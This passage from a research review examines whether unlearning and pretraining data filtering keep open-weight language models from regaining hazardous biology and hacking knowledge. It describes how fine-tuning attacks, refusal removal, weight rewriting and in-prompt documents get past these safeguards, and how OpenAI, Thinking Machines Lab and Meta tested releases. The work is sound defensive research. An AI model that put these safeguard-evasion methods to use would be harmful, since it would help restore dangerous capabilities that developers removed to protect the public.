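A company that fine-tunes models for its customers may reject data on the subject it has removed. On TOFU, a filter for the ten forgotten authors would have blocked the ineffective data but let through the questions about other writers that recovered the removed knowledge. Rejecting all data with a similar form would turn away many legitimate customers, since businesses often fine-tune on questions and answers that follow a fixed pattern.

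Subject filters have the same weakness when the aim is to keep a model refusing harmful requests. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), fine-tuning a model on 100 lists or 100 mathematics examples from a harmless dataset made it more likely to give harmful answers than fine-tuning it on 100 random examples from the same dataset.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody screens the data they use to fine-tune it. For these models, sentence form changes what an attacker has to know. An attacker could recover Basil's name by fine-tuning with a good guess at how the developer phrased the questions in the forget set, and would need no text about him. For knowledge unlearned from research papers, the form is public, and the attacker could copy it from papers on harmless subjects. A developer who tests a release only with text on nearby subjects would miss both attacks.

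## A model trained without the hazardous text

The unlearned language models in the earlier experiments had all learned the target knowledge before researchers tried to remove it. Pretraining filtering removes the hazardous text from the data before the model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology. They then attacked the models with two kinds of data, unrelated Wikipedia articles and the forget set itself.

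A filtered model is also close to the reference model that the earlier biology experiments on Zephyr and Llama 3 lacked. O'Brien's team could fine-tune a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same text and compare them.

### How the filter worked

All the models have the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers because the team wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP-Bio. Only the training data differed, so any large difference in biology scores should come from the filter.

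Both filters flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the documents in the last stage. The weak filter removed the same web pages, but in the last stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognize papers like those in the forget set. The weak filter removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

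In tests on labelled documents, the list of terms flagged 98% of those it was meant to flag. But between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the test set. One of the terms was "bioinformatics", the name of a large and mostly harmless field. The researchers accepted these errors because they preferred to remove too much text rather than too little.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Correcting a bad filter would cost far more because the model would have to be retrained. The team's training runs used a computing contract worth $476,000, even though the models are small by current standards.

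### What the filtered models still knew

WMDP-Bio has four options per question, but a model can score well above 25% by guessing from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models shown only the options all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other has 1,076 questions, and the model rates the probability of each answer separately without seeing the list of options, so it can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

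| Model | All WMDP-Bio questions | Without the 405 questions | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones scored about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice version without the 405 questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that remaining margin may come from general biology knowledge or test-taking skill.

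The filter might also have removed exercises that teach models to answer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, after removing any that the list of terms flagged. Both models gained about two points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

The unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on the full test, compared with 64.4% for Zephyr-7B, because the team stopped training it once it had passed 50%. On the two stricter versions of the test, the filters lowered accuracy by only 8 to 12 points. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr's accuracy by about 35 points, so the filtering experiments leave much less room to observe a recovery.

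### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that a developer adds after training. Like RMU, circuit breaking changes the internal signals that hazardous text produces and preserves the signals from other text. It trains a small set of added weights until the signals from hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones, which is meant to scramble how the model processes that text. The team chose this method because an earlier comparison found it the most resistant to tampering. They applied it to the unfiltered model, with and without extra training against deliberate disturbances of the internal signals.

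Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model rated answers separately. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on WikiText for thousands of steps. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed at their starting levels of about 34% to 35% on multiple-choice questions and 24% to 27% on separately rated answers.

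The articles taught the filtered models nothing that WMDP-Bio measures, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must already have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues could only infer this from how little information their ten examples contained.

In the earlier attacks on RMU and its variants, WikiText did little to restore suppressed knowledge, but those attacks used at most 1,000 examples. The attack on circuit breaking was far longer and targeted a different method. Either difference could explain why the results differed, so a safeguard that withstands a short run on Wikipedia articles may still fail in a longer one.

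The choice of unrelated fine-tuning text should matter much less for a filtered model. Training on school arithmetic undid most of RMU's effect on Llama 3, but it can't restore facts that a model never learned. It could still bring out any that the filter let through. A business that fine-tunes a well-filtered model on its customers' letters is therefore unlikely to restore hazardous knowledge by accident.

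The team tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false information and adding the results to the training data of filtered models. They hoped that false beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn, but WMDP-Bio scores often rose instead. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that text resembling biology papers helped the models exploit patterns in the test. Adjacent text could have the same effect, so a small gain after fine-tuning on biology doesn't prove that a model recovered or learned hazardous facts.

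### Fine-tuning on the forget set

The second attacker has the WMDP-Bio forget set, a collection of 24,453 scientific papers. It includes the papers the test questions came from, so it contains many of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for two passes through the collection, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

All the models improved. The one protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning, but the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the paper by the research group that led the work, uses this comparison to define tamper resistance. A filtered model counts as resistant if its score after the attack stays below the unfiltered model's, even if it has learned a good deal. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited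 high-quality data, but hopes it will be enough against attackers who have little.

Unlike an attack that undoes unlearning, this one has to teach the model new facts. The attacker had fairly little text for this, and the two passes over it came to less than 0.06% of the tokens in the original training. If the removed web pages were of average length, the filter took out about 42 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the attacker put back, though much of the removed text was harmless.

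O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards. Their attack was also longer than the others they reviewed. They report that Łucki and colleagues used at most 3,000 steps, and Deeb and Roger at most 1,570. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different models and data, and the amount of text per step can vary.

The researchers also tested an attacker who had some of the text that the filter had removed. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the 80,000 documents from the last training stage that their classifier rated most likely to be hazardous. For the same number of tokens, the forget-set papers raised scores more than these documents did, especially when the model rated each answer separately. A leak of part of the removed data could therefore help an attacker less than a smaller collection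 chosen by experts. The researchers expect the difference to shrink if the attacker has everything the filter removed.

Filtering was not the strongest defence against every attack. One attack altered the model's internal signals without changing its weights. It used 32 questions with known answers to find an alteration that made the model answer correctly. The attack worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but failed when the models rated each answer separately. The team suspects it brought out general habits for answering multiple-choice questions. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model made the attack less effective.

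### Other subjects and other kinds of model

The results for biology papers may not extend to every kind of removal. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is more durable for whole fields of science than for niche topics. They cite *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which studied models of biological sequences. That paper reports that fine-tuning may restore the excluded abilities. It also reports that, even without fine-tuning, the internal signals of one filtered model, Evo 2, could be used to make predictions about viruses comparable to an unfiltered model's.

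*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a later experiment on models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on non-viral protein sequences. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. Attackers could largely undo this filtering too, because fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored almost all of the lost performance.

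The computing needed for this recovery grew with the size of the model. Larger filtered models could be harder to attack, but the trend doesn't show that an attacker would need more data, because each training step also takes more computing in a larger model. For language models, Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

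Filtering also seems to do little against general tendencies, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested another project's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They tentatively suggest that a model can behave badly without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small share of the training documents.

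### Hazardous facts in the prompt

An attacker who has a relevant document may be able to put it in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which a language model had written from the summaries of forget-set papers. The tested model saw only the question in the closed-book version, and also saw the summary containing the answer in the open-book version.

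The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. They had learned enough language and general biology to understand a passage on a subject they knew almost nothing about.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the answer was in the prompt. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary.

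It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. In the open-book test, the attacker already has the passage containing the answer, and the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read it. The researchers note that a person with a search tool could look for the information without the model. A model would add more if it could find the right papers, combine several of them and notice errors. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than non-experts, so a model that knows the field may also search it better than a filtered one. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

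### Whether data are the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. An attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is a small expense.

Good data may be much harder to get. Li and colleagues reported spending more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial help from experts. They expect building a set of truly hazardous documents to require rarer expertise.

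The $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay. It covers expert-written questions as well as the papers, includes subjects other than biology, and paid for a carefully checked benchmark, which an attacker wouldn't need. However, in the test with removed documents, papers chosen by experts worked better than documents chosen by a classifier, which suggests that careful selection is valuable. O'Brien and colleagues don't know how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the success of an attack that uses it, and leave the question to later work.

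An attacker also has to obtain the data only once, because others can copy the dataset or a model already fine-tuned on it. People already share thousands of models with their refusals removed, and they could also share a filtered model after someone had added the missing knowledge. Data that is hard to obtain would therefore be a bigger obstacle to people working alone than to a group that shares its work.

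Casper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, are unsure how large this barrier is and whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse. Casper and O'Brien are the first two authors of both papers, so the doubt comes partly from the people who proposed the argument. The later paper doesn't give an alternative estimate of the cost.

Capable AI models could make expert work cheaper. O'Brien's team used a language model to compile the filter's list of terms and to label about 75,000 web documents, which would have taken specialists a long time. But they didn't measure how much this would save an attacker, and the data their classifier selected made a weaker attack than the data experts selected. If an AI model could supply the missing facts itself, anyone able to get them from it would have little reason to teach them to a weaker model.

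The data barrier is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. There is much better evidence about attackers who have only unrelated text. In O'Brien's test, such an attacker gained nothing from the filtered models, even with cheap computing.

### The same model with different weights

Even a fixed number of fine-tuning steps may be a misleading measure of resistance, because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs and still respond differently to further training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) reexamined two of O'Brien's models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They rewrote each model's weights without changing any of its outputs, then fine-tuned the original and rewritten versions.

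The attacker in this experiment has most of the test questions. The researchers set aside 100 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and fine-tuned each model on the other 1,173 in a single pass of 293 updates. They repeated this three times with the questions in different orders and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 held-out questions | Updates to first reach 60% on training questions (median) |
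|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Before the weights were rewritten, the filtered model finished about ten points behind the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rewriting them removed that gap. The researchers also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one, without removing any of the unfiltered model's knowledge. They argue that the resistance O'Brien's team measured reflects how the weights happened to be written, and that filtering itself may provide little or no resistance.

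The accuracies on held-out questions don't support such a strong conclusion. Training accuracy partly measures how well a model has memorized answers that the attacker already had. On questions the attacker didn't have, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0%, against 60.0% for the unfiltered model. Rewriting closed more than half of the original 14.7-point gap. With 100 questions and three runs, chance could explain the remaining six points or hide a larger difference.

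The comparison also favours the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model to learn faster but compared it with the original unfiltered model. By their reasoning, a safeguard should be judged by the fastest-learning version of the model that an attacker can easily reach, so a fair test would also try to speed up the unfiltered model. If it also learned faster, some of the gap between the two might return.

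The researchers used the full set of test questions, including 405 that models can answer without reading the question, so some of the improvement may come from learning to exploit the patterns that make this possible. Questions about the same virus can also reveal the answers to each other. Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from WMDP to avoid this problem.

The attack was also short, with 293 updates against O'Brien's 10,000 steps, and it used questions and answers instead of papers. It used the simplest rule for updating weights, and Rosati and colleagues note that other rules need their own analysis. They did not repeat the long attack with the forget set, so it is unknown whether a rewritten filtered model would catch up in that test.

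Even so, the experiment weakens any claim based on a count of training steps. If a change that takes little compute and leaves every output the same can greatly alter how fast a model learns, the number of steps the model withstands depends partly on how its weights are written. A developer who reports only that number hasn't shown how the model would fare against an attacker who rewrites the weights first.

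The objection applies to attackers who already have data on the target subject. It gives no reason to doubt the result for unrelated text, because rewriting adds no knowledge to a model and Wikipedia articles don't contain the missing facts. It also doesn't make data on the target subject easier to obtain. The 1,173 questions that Rosati's attacker used are far less text than the forget set, but experts had to write them.

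### Why removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues also prove that the amount of information left in a model's weights can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. One of their examples is a model that consists of a single number, θ, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. The model trains on 11 examples, one at a time. The correct answer is *Y*, which is either 1 or −1, for the one hazardous example and 0 for the ten harmless ones. The loss on an example is half the squared distance between θ and the correct answer.

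Suppose the step size in training is 0.1, so each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the current answer. If the hazardous example comes last, θ stays at 0 until the final step and ends at 0.1*Y*. If it comes first, θ moves to 0.1*Y* at once, and each of the ten harmless examples then shrinks it by a tenth. It ends at

0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ × *Y* ≈ 0.035*Y*.

In both cases θ is positive if *Y* is 1 and negative if *Y* is −1. Anyone who inspects the weight can learn the answer from its sign, so both models have the same mutual information with the answer, which is the measure Deeb and Roger use.

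The attacker then fine-tunes the model on the hazardous example with a step size of 0.01. Each step removes 1% of the distance between θ and *Y*, which multiplies the loss by 0.99². After *s* steps, the loss is

0.99²ˢ × (loss at release).

The attack succeeds when the loss is 0.35 or less.

| Position of the hazardous example | θ at release | Loss at release | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
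| Last | 0.1*Y* | 0.405 | 8 |
| First | 0.035*Y* | 0.466 | 15 |

Recovery takes nearly twice as long in the second case, although both models saw the same examples and contain the same information. The harmless examples moved the output further from the hazardous answer but did not erase that answer from the model. Rosati and colleagues saw a similar trend in a small language model, which generally relearned a task faster when that task had come later in training.

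In another of their examples, the released model has no information about the answers to recover, but the task is easy to learn from the input. The input is 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same as the input. The model multiplies the input by a number *a*, which is 0 at release, so its output is always 0. A single training step of size 1 changes *a* to 1, which makes every answer correct.

A filtered language model could be in a similar position, though to a lesser degree. It lacks the hazardous facts, but its knowledge of English and general biology may help it learn them quickly from a suitable text. The example can't show how quickly, because a real subject contains many facts that don't follow from the question. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack. Their proof rules out only a guarantee based on missing information alone.

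They also showed that recovery speed can be misleading. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to recognize certain categories of news article, then made it unlearn them. The model needed 252 steps on average to relearn them. A copy that had never been trained on those categories learned them in 75, although it was much worse at recognizing the categories the unlearned model had kept. Researchers who treated fast recovery as a sign of surviving knowledge would wrongly conclude that the copy remembered more about the unlearned categories than the model that had been trained on them.

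## How developers modelled the attacker before releasing weights

In the earlier experiments, researchers could try several attackers on the same model and compare the results. A developer about to publish weights must decide which attackers to test, and whether the model is released can depend on that choice. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI simulated a well-funded team of experts. Thinking Machines Lab and Meta made different assumptions about attackers for their own open-weight models.

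### OpenAI's well-funded attacker

Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all from OpenAI, object that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker can change. They therefore attacked a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b.

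The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect data on the target subject and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They used the training software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so in practice their attacker also had the tools of a leading AI company.

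The biology data were much richer than the ten papers or the background articles in the unlearning experiments. They included public question sets (such as the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP), private datasets, some made with outside specialists, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this data. They also trained the model to search the web as it worked, so the biology tests measured its ability to find information as well as the knowledge in its weights.

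For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could search the web here too, but the researchers blocked sites with solutions.

### What the altered models could do

To assess how much the altered models would add to what people could already use, Wallace and colleagues compared them with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model is at that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

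| Biology test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
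| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |

The version of gpt-oss intended for release refused to give written answers and so scored zero. After the fine-tuning, the model exceeded the human experts' score of roughly 20%, which testing only the release version would not have shown. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made training data for that skill. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

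Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, neither of which helped much with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and even after fine-tuning, web searches helped the model make progress only 4% of the time.

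If that explanation is right, an attacker could have obtained much of the biology gain without the specialist datasets, which may have added less than the cheaper part of the attack.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not fine-tuned the three open-weight models they compared it with, so those models could be more capable than their scores indicate. The comparison is therefore cautious, because it probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds.

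### Halving the biology text

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned. It filtered hazardous biological text out of the pretraining data, using filters built for GPT-4o, and cut several other biology-related datasets by about half. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cut. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing and expected it to do better on biology, but the two models did about equally well.

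Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, in contrast to O'Brien's filtered models. They suggest that filtering may be sensitive to implementation details and complain that developers often don't publish these, including how much data they removed.

The comparison with o4-mini can't show what the filter for hazardous text achieved, because the only difference in training data that Wallace and colleagues mention is the halving of a collection of documents. Halving a collection leaves most facts that appear in several of its documents, whereas O'Brien's strong filter removed every document it flagged. The two models compared may also differ in other ways that affect their biology scores. O'Brien's team avoided this problem by training models that differed only in their data.

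Wallace and colleagues suggest that if half the biology text made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it. They acknowledge that restoring the documents their filter removed, which are the equivalent of the full forget set, might have raised the scores further, but they did not try this. Their worst-case attacker therefore had a seven-figure computing budget and specialist data, but not the text that OpenAI had considered dangerous enough to remove.

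### Inkling and the two questions

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model that accepts text, images and sound, on July 15, 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published about two weeks later, the company bases decisions about releasing weights on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it.

A developer answers the first question by testing what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. The second question concerns everyone else's defences, such as whether organizations can patch their software early or catch an attack in progress. The company's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said in April 2026 had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Such a model could help defenders patch their systems first, or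 help attackers exploit the many systems that remain unpatched.

On this view, the same model could be too risky to publish one year and acceptable the next. Thinking Machines Lab proposes to widen access in stages, through monitored online access, fine-tuning on the company's servers and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supports.

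The company tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, for ordinary misuse, and with harmful text, image or audio prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organizations also tested the model before release. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The company's assessment also included a fine-tuning study meant to elicit the model's worst-case capabilities.

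Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also describes tests on variants with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The company doesn't explain how it made these variants, what data it used or how they scored, so a reader can't tell whether it also trained them on specialist data. Such training can reveal what a model could learn or recover, while suppressing refusals reveals what it already knows. The card's safety scores, such as 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, come from the released model, whose refusals a downloader can remove.

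Because Inkling is not among the most capable models, Thinking Machines Lab's main question in deciding whether to release it was whether it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company concluded that this was unlikely. It doesn't consider it enough to find that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities, so it also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, accessibility or ease of customization could make a harmful capability easier to use.

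### Separating danger from general intelligence

Thinking Machines Lab is investigating whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It hopes to reduce capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge by choosing the pretraining data or changing the model afterwards. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

O'Brien's filtered models lost little general ability, which is evidence that filtering can work for biology, at least in a fairly small model. Hacking knowledge may be harder to separate out. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because the knowledge involved is so closely tied to defensive work.

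Most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking tasks came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. A later model that was better at long tasks of any kind would probably be better at hacking too, even if its developer had added no knowledge of the subject, and removing specialist text can't prevent that improvement.

### What a worst-case test leaves out

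A test with a strong attacker estimates how bad misuse could get. If a well-funded team of experts can't make a model dangerous, people with less money and poorer data presumably can't either, so the developer doesn't need to guess who will download the model or what they will train it on. This is a good argument for OpenAI's approach. It also applies to accidents, because a business can't accidentally restore a dangerous capability that experts tried and failed to produce.

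The argument depends on how close the test came to the true maximum. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete. For example, they had plenty of cryptography challenges but no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also gave the model only basic tools. They tried several ways to improve the hacking scores, including training on another model's successful solutions, but none added more than four percentage points. Nobody can withdraw published weights when a better attack appears, so a developer needs some margin between the measured maximum and the level it considers dangerous.

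A worst-case test is less informative when the altered model is dangerous. The capability might require expert data and millions of dollars, or it might return after fine-tuning on ten general biology papers, as it did for RMU in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues. Far more people could do the latter, but the altered model might score the same in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, the developer would have to repeat the test with less money and less relevant data.

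Wallace and colleagues set out to ask how easily someone could apply their methods after release. Their separate results for a model that had lost only its refusals help to answer this, since removing refusals takes few resources. But they list ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores may not capture, and they don't measure how capability grows with the attacker's budget or data.

OpenAI also recognizes that fine-tuning for harmless purposes, such as general science, could produce dangerous skills. Its experiments don't test this, because it trained the models for harmful compliance, biology or hacking, and never on ordinary business text. This omission matters less for gpt-oss than it would for an unlearned model. OpenAI relied on refusals and filtered pretraining data, so fine-tuning on customers' letters might weaken the refusals, but the model had no deliberately suppressed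 knowledge to recover. For a model unlearned with RMU, the same omission would leave a known weakness untested.

Thinking Machines Lab usefully considered who can use a model as well as what it can do. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialized processors, so it can't run on an ordinary home computer. But an attacker could rent the hardware. The company also offers Inkling through Tinker, its own fine-tuning service.

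Staged release could also reveal whether ordinary fine-tuning data accidentally restores a removed capability. A company could first let customers fine-tune the protected model on its servers, then test the resulting versions and correct the model if needed before publishing any weights. This would show little about determined attackers, though, because they could wait for the weights.

Ecosystem readiness is harder to measure than a model's test score, and it depends on people outside the company, such as the administrators who must install patches.

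### An attacker who doesn't fine-tune

Meta assumed a much weaker attacker for Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models, so it leaves malicious fine-tuning out of its tests.

Meta compared the unaltered Code World Model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model scored 63.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, while the others scored between 61.4% and 70.5%. It solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and the others solved between 7 and 11. In chemistry and biology it did no better than the other models, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk meaningfully.

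The person who misuses a model doesn't have to be the one who fine-tunes it, which weakens this assumption. One expert could fine-tune Code World Model and share the result, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed.

Leaving out fine-tuning can also distort the scores. Meta noticed that models sometimes gave general advice on solving a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, possibly because of their safety training. It suspects that these "soft refusals" contributed to gpt-oss-120b's failure on all the hardest challenges in one set. Someone who removed the refusals might get a higher score from the same model.

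Meta's approach is still a reasonable way to estimate what most people could do with the model as published. It is cheap, and Meta looked carefully for the settings that produced the model's best performance. If Code World Model as released is no more capable than gpt-oss-120b, an attacker may also gain little by starting from it, although Meta did not test whether the two models respond equally well to fine-tuning. Meta calls malicious fine-tuning a valuable direction and intends to explore it in future evaluations.

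### How rare published tests are

Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They base this partly on a survey of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. OpenAI was the only developer of the ten to report any tampering tests. Six reported choosing training data with safety in mind, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance or releasing a model in stages.

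The survey covers what developers published, and Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. They also included only one model family from each of the ten organizations with the most downloads, which left out the Kimi models.

Their statement fits that sample but is now out of date, because Thinking Machines Lab has reported a worst-case fine-tuning study of Inkling. It could still be correct if "frontier" covers only the most capable models, since the company says Inkling is not one of them. Published tests of this kind remain rare, and the detailed safety report for Code World Model does not include one.

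Ordinary fine-tuning is a main selling point of open-weight models. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it told customers they can "customize it with their own data". Many people who alter such a model will therefore have no interest in its hazardous knowledge, and a test built around a malicious expert doesn't represent what they do.

### A baseline that rises with each release

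OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab all justified their releases partly by comparing their models with open-weight models that people could already download. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is freely available. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI had to show that gpt-oss added little beyond existing models, and Meta later included gpt-oss-120b among the existing models it compared with its own.

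Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could in this way bring open-weight models to a high level of risk without a clear jump at any single release. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They partly guarded against this problem in their own study by also comparing gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had assessed against a fixed definition of high risk.

The baseline has since risen considerably, at least in programming. In Amazon's comparison on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored 77.9% and 74.2%, ahead of two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On a test of scientific computing tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%, against 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests don't measure how dangerous a model is, but a developer who checks only whether a new model exceeds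 the best open-weight model now available is setting a looser limit than OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2.

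## Stating the attacker's data in a release assessment

When a developer reports that unlearning cut a model's WMDP-Bio score from 64% to 30%, the lower score applies to the model as published. It may rise again depending on what data people later train the model on, and the experiments had different results for encyclopedia articles, biology papers and the forget set. An assessor can list the data each likely attacker could get, test each kind, and claim no more than the tests support.

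### From a list of actors to a set of tests

A release assessment should first list the people who might fine-tune the model, including those who mean no harm, since they can also restore a removed capability.

| Who fine-tunes the model | Text they could get | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A business adapting the model for its customers | Its own letters and records | Several unrelated datasets |
| A malicious person with no knowledge of the subject | Anything general and public | The same datasets, with longer training |
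| A graduate in a neighbouring field | Textbooks and articles on nearby subjects | Adjacent text that lacks the test answers |
| Someone who holds some of the removed documents | Part of the forget set | Training on that part, with questions about the rest |
| A team of specialists | Most of what the developer removed | The full forget set |

One dataset per row isn't enough, because the result can depend on which dataset the tester chooses. Training on school arithmetic undid most of RMU's effect on Llama 3, whereas short training runs on Wikipedia text had little effect on other models unlearned with similar methods. In the experiment on fictitious authors, training on questions with the same sentence form as the forget set brought back names that training on text about those authors did not. A tester who used only Wikipedia, or only text on the right topic, could have approved a safeguard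 that other data would defeat.

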